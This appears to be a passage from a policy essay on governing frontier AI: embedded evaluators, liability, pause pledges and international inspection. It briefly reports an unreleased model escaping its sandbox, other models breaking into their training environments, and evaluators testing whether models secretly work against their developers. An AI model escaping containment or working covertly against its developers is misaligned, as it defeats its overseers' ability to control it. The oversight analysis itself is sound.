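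| Missing means | Ways to verify agreements, scheduled review | Rivals can agree without much trust, and correct weak first rules | The Montreal Protocol's reviews |

These remedies depend on one another. A company has less to fear from liability if nobody outside can find out what it did, and an evaluator's report changes little if the company loses nothing by ignoring it.

### Outside evaluators

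The evidence that AI forecasters lack often already exists inside AI companies. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and see much of what its staff see. In October 2026 Anthropic gave this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

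The terms of an outside evaluator's access matter more than the announcement of it. Six METR employees use Anthropic's hardware and offices and have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can object publicly to a redaction. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

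OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six has four months to test whether training gave OpenAI's models a reason to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the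 access, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed a proposed standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks companies to use several evaluators, give them full editorial control and never make payment depend on what they find. The condition on editorial control would have ruled out General Motors' right to approve the Bureau of Mines' papers on leaded petrol. A harder problem is that the AI companies choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. A government agency could assign the evaluators instead.

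Outside evaluators have already produced the kind of evidence that the dispute over an intelligence explosion depends on. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Incident reporting is cheaper but covers only what has already gone wrong. Its value depends on when the duty to report begins. A rule that began at release would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which started in an internal test. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or release it, and to make serious incidents public, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

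### Liability, insurance and audits

Liability addresses incentive failure directly by making a company pay for the harm it causes, but no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $10 billion to eliminate the risk of a $20 trillion catastrophe. The precaution is worthwhile for society if the catastrophe's probability is above 0.05%. The company can lose at most $500 billion, so on financial grounds it would act only if the probability were above 2%, which is 40 times as high.

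Insurance can replace the risk of a rare, large loss with a regular payment. If an insurer thought a company had a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, it would have to charge at least $500 million a year. Evaluators who halved the risk would save the company about $250 million a year, and the insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and none could cover the largest losses. Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, and Congress required reactor operators to carry insurance but capped their liability, which left part of the risk with the public.

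Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation to it, so that a company could not use its compliance with AI law to escape a lawsuit. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that audits and risk reports would force a reluctant company to change. He values the current reports because companies have disclosed embarrassing things in them. But he does not see how a law could prevent a determined company from gaming the reports it requires, and he notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and another for its own policy.

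### Promises to pause

Anthropic introduced the best-known pre-committed trigger in AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause.

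The trigger worked at least once, when acting on it required little sacrifice. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is similar. It requires safeguards before release for systems that reach a "high" level of ability, and also during development for those that reach a "critical" level. It says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

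Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version included a commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version replaced it with published safety goals, regular risk reports and a set of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. The company had always been free to revise the policy, and it has since strengthened other parts. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports.

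Both companies nevertheless paused some work within months. OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause in training for new releases lasted two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models' break-ins. In November it said it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said no incident had prompted this delay, which it used to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

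Outsiders have little way to check such a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It acknowledges that Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. The disclosure makes the delay more believable but does not oblige Anthropic to continue it.

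Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Under Amodei's proposed law, they would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that he has said would greatly reduce the risk.

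### What makes a commitment bind

| Commitment | Who judges whether the promise is kept | Who pays for breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy's deadline of 1998 | The courts | Taxpayers, through the Judgment Fund | Missed |
| Swedish reactor law of 1977 | The government | The utility, which could not fuel its reactor | Utilities produced a disposal plan |
| Anthropic's pledge of 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic, in reputation only | Dropped in 2026 |
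| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic, in reputation only | Announced in November 2026 |
| Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency could extend it | The company, if Congress set penalties | Not law |

The waste deadline had a precise date and a contract that courts enforced, but it still failed because the department was not the one paying the damages. Anthropic's pledge had a weaker design because the company judged its own compliance and could rewrite the promise, and keeping it would have hurt the company most when rivals were closest. The Swedish law worked without fines or lawsuits because a utility could not get what it wanted until it met the condition.

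Amodei's last principle follows the Swedish pattern because it would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Such a law would also bind competitors, so no company would fall behind by obeying it. Without one, a pause depends on each company's goodwill. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, but agreement with rivals may be hard to reach (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a slowdown would have hurt it less than usual.

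### The case for waiting

Early rules can write a wrong forecast into law, as the Privacy Act did by covering only government files. An AI law that covered only the largest training runs could fail in the same way if most progress came from better software. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to the slow-moving Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, but acknowledges that good rules were hard to design while AI's effects were unclear.

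Scheduled reviews, like those in the Montreal Protocol, are one answer to this objection. The protocol's reviews happen every four years, so at ten times the pace they would happen about every five months. Congress rarely revises a law that quickly, so it would have to let an agency adjust the details. Rules that require measurement are also safer than rules that prescribe a method, since measurements stay useful if the forecast changes.

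Rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the leading laboratories can afford the lawyers to shape the rules and keep others out (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Le Pogam also argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei, whose company was leading the race, but concludes that the industry should not regulate itself.

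DuPont also expected to gain from limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. A rule can therefore help an incumbent and still prevent the harm. The objection is stronger for AI, because a few companies with unchecked power over the technology would be a danger in themselves. That danger is a good reason to have evaluators the companies do not choose, and to let courts review the regulator's actions.

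Delay would also postpone benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a number invented for illustration. A year's delay would then mean 10 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so the delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the probability of such a catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. In 2022, superforecasters put the total risk up to 2100 at 2.1%, so a year's delay would have to remove about 60% of it. On the AI experts' estimate of 12%, it would have to remove only about a tenth. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for delay if the catastrophe were extinction. It is not an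 argument against evaluators or incident reports, which need not delay anything by much.

The last objection is that society should build resilience instead of trying to predict particular disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view of AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that anyone can list the coming problems, so they favour measures that improve decisions in general or would help in many possible futures. Fixing insecure computer systems, for example, helps against both criminals and runaway AI agents. Resilience works best for harms that people can survive and learn from. It would not have removed the fragments of Fengyun-1C from orbit, and it would be of little use after a lasting loss of control over AI. Someone also has to forecast which harms people could recover from.

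MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation requires little sacrifice even if the danger never comes, and that waiting for certainty means waiting too long. This is persuasive for measures that require little sacrifice, but not for a long slowdown, which requires a large one whether or not the danger is real.

### Proposals for international control

Amodei's plan relies mainly on American law, supplemented by talks between Washington and Beijing. He says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly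 to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland also cites a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would limit the computing power used for training and have monitors track the chips.

The failure of 1946 suggests that the order of steps matters. A proposal that asked China to open its laboratories while the United States kept its lead would meet the same objection as Baruch's plan. Lifland's plan has the leading country move first, which is less dangerous with AI than it was with bombs because a country can end a pause in training much faster than it can rebuild a destroyed arsenal. In the game described earlier, being cheated scored 0, so moving first was worthwhile only if the chance that the other side would follow was more than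 one in three. If being cheated scored 0.8 instead, that threshold would fall to about 9%. A long pause would use up more of the lead and raise the threshold again.

The 1946 talks also began late. The square-root example suggests that countries should bargain before anyone has won, but by 1946 the United States alone had the bomb. The United States and China are closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were then, which makes a bargain easier. The failure of the 1946 talks does not prove that a fairer offer would succeed, since Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. It also does not prove that control is impossible, since it was a single case from before satellites made monitoring easier.

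Inspection remains the hardest part. METR's access to Anthropic suggests that outsiders can assess a laboratory's risks without seeing its most valuable secrets, but METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic chose, and a laboratory would be much more wary of inspectors from a rival state. Monitors could instead count chips and measure the electricity that data centres use, which would expose fewer secrets. Whether that would be enough depends on whether AI experiments have to grow with the largest models, an unknown that also bears on the intelligence explosion. If they do, a cheating country would need big data centres that others could detect, but if small experiments are enough, it could hide a secret programme more easily.

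An agreement doesn't have to solve this at the start. The alert channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on is a weak first measure, like the 50% cut in CFCs agreed in 1987. The two governments could add scheduled reviews like the Montreal Protocol's, but hold them every few months and start with what companies in both countries already measure.
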